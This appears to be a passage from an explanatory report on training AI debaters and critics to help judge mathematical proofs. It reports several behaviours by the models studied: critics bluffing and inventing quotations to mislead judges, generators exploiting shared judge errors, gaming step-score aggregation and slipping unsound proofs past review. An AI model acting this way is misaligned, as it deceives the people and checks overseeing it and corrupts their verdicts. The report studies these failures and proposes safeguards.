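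The limit didn't make the critic honest. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but attacking them earned more reward, and by late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. It sometimes found real gaps and sometimes quibbled over the wording of a problem. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and restricting it to fewer than 50 words, the critic often invented quotations from the solution.

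Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a lying critic because they discard it after training and keep only the generator's first answer. But they worry that the limit may exclude substantive criticism. The administrator would want a critic to help read a proof, and so shouldn't use one trained this way.

A short word limit matters little when an objection fits in a few words, as the tree with three points does. An objection to step 112 of the administrator's proof could need many more words. In 150 words, the critic could probably only name the theorem and the condition that fails, and the judge would have to work out the rest.

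Extra rounds could provide some of the missing space. Letting the generator reply to the critique improved both the judge's performance and the generator's accuracy when the judge was weakened, but in preliminary tests with the standard judge it made no difference. A long dispute might need several such exchanges, and each would give both sides another chance to bluff.

### When the critic wins by misleading the judge

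Kenton and colleagues compare their results with those of a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026). In that experiment too, the generator became more accurate, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections.

These two results can occur together because training compares a model's attempts with one another. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. After the critic learns to bluff, the judge accepts 40% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. A right answer is still more likely to be accepted than a wrong one, so the generator keeps improving. But a foundation that used this judge to award prizes would reject 60% of valid submissions.

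The two groups used different models and problems. Wells and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on problems it could already mostly solve, and limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. Kenton and colleagues suspect the limit was meant to make the easy problems harder. Their own model had more room to improve at both solving and criticizing, and its private reasoning had no such limit. With so many differences, nobody can say which one kept their judge reliable for longer.

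It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. Gould and colleagues (2026) approximated training by selecting the best of many attempts, and according to Kenton and colleagues' summary, they found little extra benefit from improving the critic. But in preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, using an untrained critic was no better than using no critic.

In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained a critic using the correct answers, and it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. When they instead rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or may have changed its verdict too rarely.

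### Mistakes that a jury might correct

Random mistakes by a judge do less harm than systematic ones, which recur whenever the same kind of claim comes up, because a debater can learn to steer toward those claims. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warned that debaters might find a "bug" in the human judge. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) showed in theory that systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and proposed using juries of varied judges to address this.

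Suppose each of three judges would wrongly accept 10 out of 1,000 false claims. A model facing one judge has 10 claims to exploit. If the model needs two of the three judges to accept a claim, and no two judges would accept the same false claim, it has none. But if a single false claim fools two judges, the model can get it accepted every time. A panel of judges with a low average error rate can therefore fail badly once the model learns in training to make that claim.

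Model judges tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations between judges' errors of 0.94 to 0.97 in juries made up of one Qwen model and 0.66 to 0.71 in juries of MiniMax models. By the usual formula for averaging correlated votes, seven judges with a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. Mixing model families didn't make the errors independent.

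Carro and colleagues found that discussion after a debate raised the accuracy of varied seven-model panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels made up of one model got slightly worse. Members of the varied panels were also assigned different personalities, so the benefit may not have come from using different models. Human panels did best when confident votes counted for more. With that weighting, the accuracy of three-person panels rose from 45.8% to 65.3% after a debate. No debater in these tests had trained against a jury, so the tests don't show how long the benefit would last if one did.

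### Training models to write checkable solutions

Another approach is to reward a model for solutions that a weaker checker can verify. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on grade-school mathematics with *prover-verifier games*. They trained a small verifier to predict whether solutions were right, and another model to play two roles. As the "helpful" prover, it wrote correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and as the "sneaky" prover, it wrote wrong solutions to fool the verifier.

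Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People given little time got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions but worse at checking the sneaky prover's, which became more convincing. A model trained only to give correct answers solved more problems than one trained with this method, but its solutions became harder to follow.

The verifier learned from problems with known answers, which the administrator's field may not have. Kenton and colleagues tried to help the judge more simply, by asking the generator to write short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster. They suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics. A developer therefore can't assume that a clearer format will make a judge harder to fool.

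### Rewarding each step

A developer could instead use a process reward model's step scores as the reward. The model being trained can then exploit how those scores combine into one number.

| How the scores combine | How to raise the reward without better reasoning | Made-up example |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Add easy steps around a bad one | One step at 0.05 and 19 at 0.98 average 0.93, but with 199 at 0.98 the average is almost 0.98 |
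| Product | Merge or skip steps | Twenty steps at 0.98 give 0.67, but five give 0.90 |
| Minimum | Make the worst step vague enough to look acceptable | Raising one score from 0.05 to 0.90 raises the reward just as much |

Multiplying the step scores rewards a model for leaving out the detail that a lay reviewer needs. Taking the minimum removes the incentive to pad, but it gives the model especially much to gain from the scorer's blind spots, because the whole reward can depend on hiding one bad step. These examples show which strategies would raise the reward, but not how quickly a particular model would discover them.

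A solution can also avoid the intended reasoning without containing a wrong step. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) gives the example of *bisection*, which finds a numerical answer by repeatedly halving the range in which it must lie. Every halving can be correct even though the problem was meant to test a mathematical analysis. Only about 42% of the solutions that a step checker flagged for such shortcuts actually contained one. A shortcut is harmless if only the number is needed, but it matters if the reward was meant to train the model to do the analysis.

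### Short answers and long arguments

In their debate-training experiments, Kenton and colleagues measured only whether the final answer to a competition problem was right, and told the judge to decide on the same basis. A generator that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning still counted as correct, so the experiments don't show that a model learned to write sound arguments.

This also made the judge's task harder, because even when a critic exposed a real flaw, the judge still had to work out whether the answer happened to be right. Proofs avoid this difficulty, as they do in debates without training, but nobody has tested debate training on anything like the administrator's 200 dependent steps. Researchers could start with proofs that specialists have already found valid or invalid, and hide those verdicts during training as Kenton and colleagues hid the correct answers.

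Even a small set of flawed verdicts could do harm. When Kenton and colleagues trained a generator on a fifth of their problems, its gains in convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than its gains in mathematics. They suggest this is because a judge has the same weaknesses on every question, while mathematical skill is more specific to each problem. If a company trained a model on a few hundred of the foundation's verdicts, the model could therefore learn to get past the review even in fields the foundation has never judged.

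Before sharing its verdicts, the foundation should set aside some of its test proofs so that no developer can train on them. After each round of training, it should repeat its reliability test and have specialists read a new sample of accepted proofs. If the acceptance rate rises while the share of sound proofs in that sample falls, the model is probably learning to get unsound proofs past the review, and the company should stop using the foundation's verdicts as a reward.
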